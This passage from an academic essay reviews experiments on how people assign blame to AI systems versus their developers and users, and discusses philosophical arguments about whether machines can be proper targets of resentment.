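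People's actions may reveal more than their ratings. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program offered people an unfair split of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, which looks more like resentment than any rating does. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer, so they seem to have seen that their response made little sense.

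### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Whether giving an AI a personality reduces the blame on its company depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Joo made participants divide 100% of the responsibility, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. Under this method, giving the AI a personality cut the company's share from 29% to 23%, a difference that only just passed a lenient one-sided test. When participants could give each party as much blame as they liked, the company's blame did not fall.

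*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) raises the same worry, that making participants divide a fixed total of responsibility may have exaggerated the shift in responsibility. Participants split responsibility between a selfish decision-maker and an adviser, but differences in how they split it did not carry over to how much of their own money they would spend on punishing the decision-maker. Courts do divide fault into percentages, though, so the format suits the mock jurors better than a study of moral opinion.

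Carro and Lagnado found signs of a shift in blame even with separate scales. In one experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing. But the two groups were recruited for different experiments and had average ages of 45 and 38, so they may have differed in other ways. Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's blame, while the AI's stayed about the same.

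People can also distinguish the two kinds of blame. In the 2023 experiments by Lima and colleagues, a program rejected a job applicant called Taylor. When the stated reason was her sex, participants blamed the program's developer and the hiring firm more, but they did not blame the program more. We would expect this if they thought the discrimination showed something about the humans.

There is little evidence that people who are free to blame everyone will excuse a company because they also blame its machine. That is more likely when someone has to divide a fixed sum, or when the company lets its machine speak for it, as with Grok.

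### Could enough blame make a machine blameworthy?

On one reading of Strawson, being responsible just means being a proper target of resentment under our practices, so machines would become responsible if everybody came to blame them. Stuart and Kneer lean this way when they write that the court of public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. They also say, more cautiously, that blaming a machine doesn't settle whether it is a proper object of blame.

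Even on this reading, the experiments don't show that our practices have changed. Nearly two thirds of the mock jurors never faulted the AI. In the 2023 experiments, how much participants blamed a machine depended mainly on whether they thought machines could be blamed at all, and those who mentioned its developers or users tended to blame it less. The people in these studies disagree about whether machines are exempt from blame, and we can't determine who is right by counting how many take each side.

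A practice of blame also includes standards that people can use to correct it. Ungless and colleagues mention that medieval courts put animals on trial. If a court that convicted a pig also excused infants because they didn't understand what they were doing, it had the same reason to excuse the pig.

Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, give another reason not to defer to common practice: blame often follows power and stereotype. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn's neighbours in a slaveholding town would have blamed him for helping a slave escape. Reactions to machines can be mistaken in similar ways. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study of voice assistants in which men preferred apologies in a female voice to apologies in a male one, though the voice has no bearing on whether an assistant is sorry.

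A society's practices can determine whether wearing a hat in church is disrespectful. But a scarecrow left in a pew with its hat on shows no disrespect, however many people it offends. They can properly resent whoever put it there. Similarly, a society could make AI systems liable for damages, but it could not decide that a system which values nothing had shown somebody disregard. This is what we would expect on the reading De Mesel defends, where responsibility has conditions of its own. Most drivers have probably been angry with a car that wouldn't start, even though cars don't deserve anger.

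Ungless and colleagues worry that victims may remain dissatisfied if the law punishes only a developer, because people can't choose what will satisfy them. They don't claim that machines deserve punishment. The victims' dissatisfaction would be a good reason to study what they want, and perhaps to give them some ceremony or explanation that helps, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the machine wronged them. Since people who had the developers in mind tended to blame the machine less, it would be worth testing whether victims still want to see a system punished after they learn how it came to harm them.
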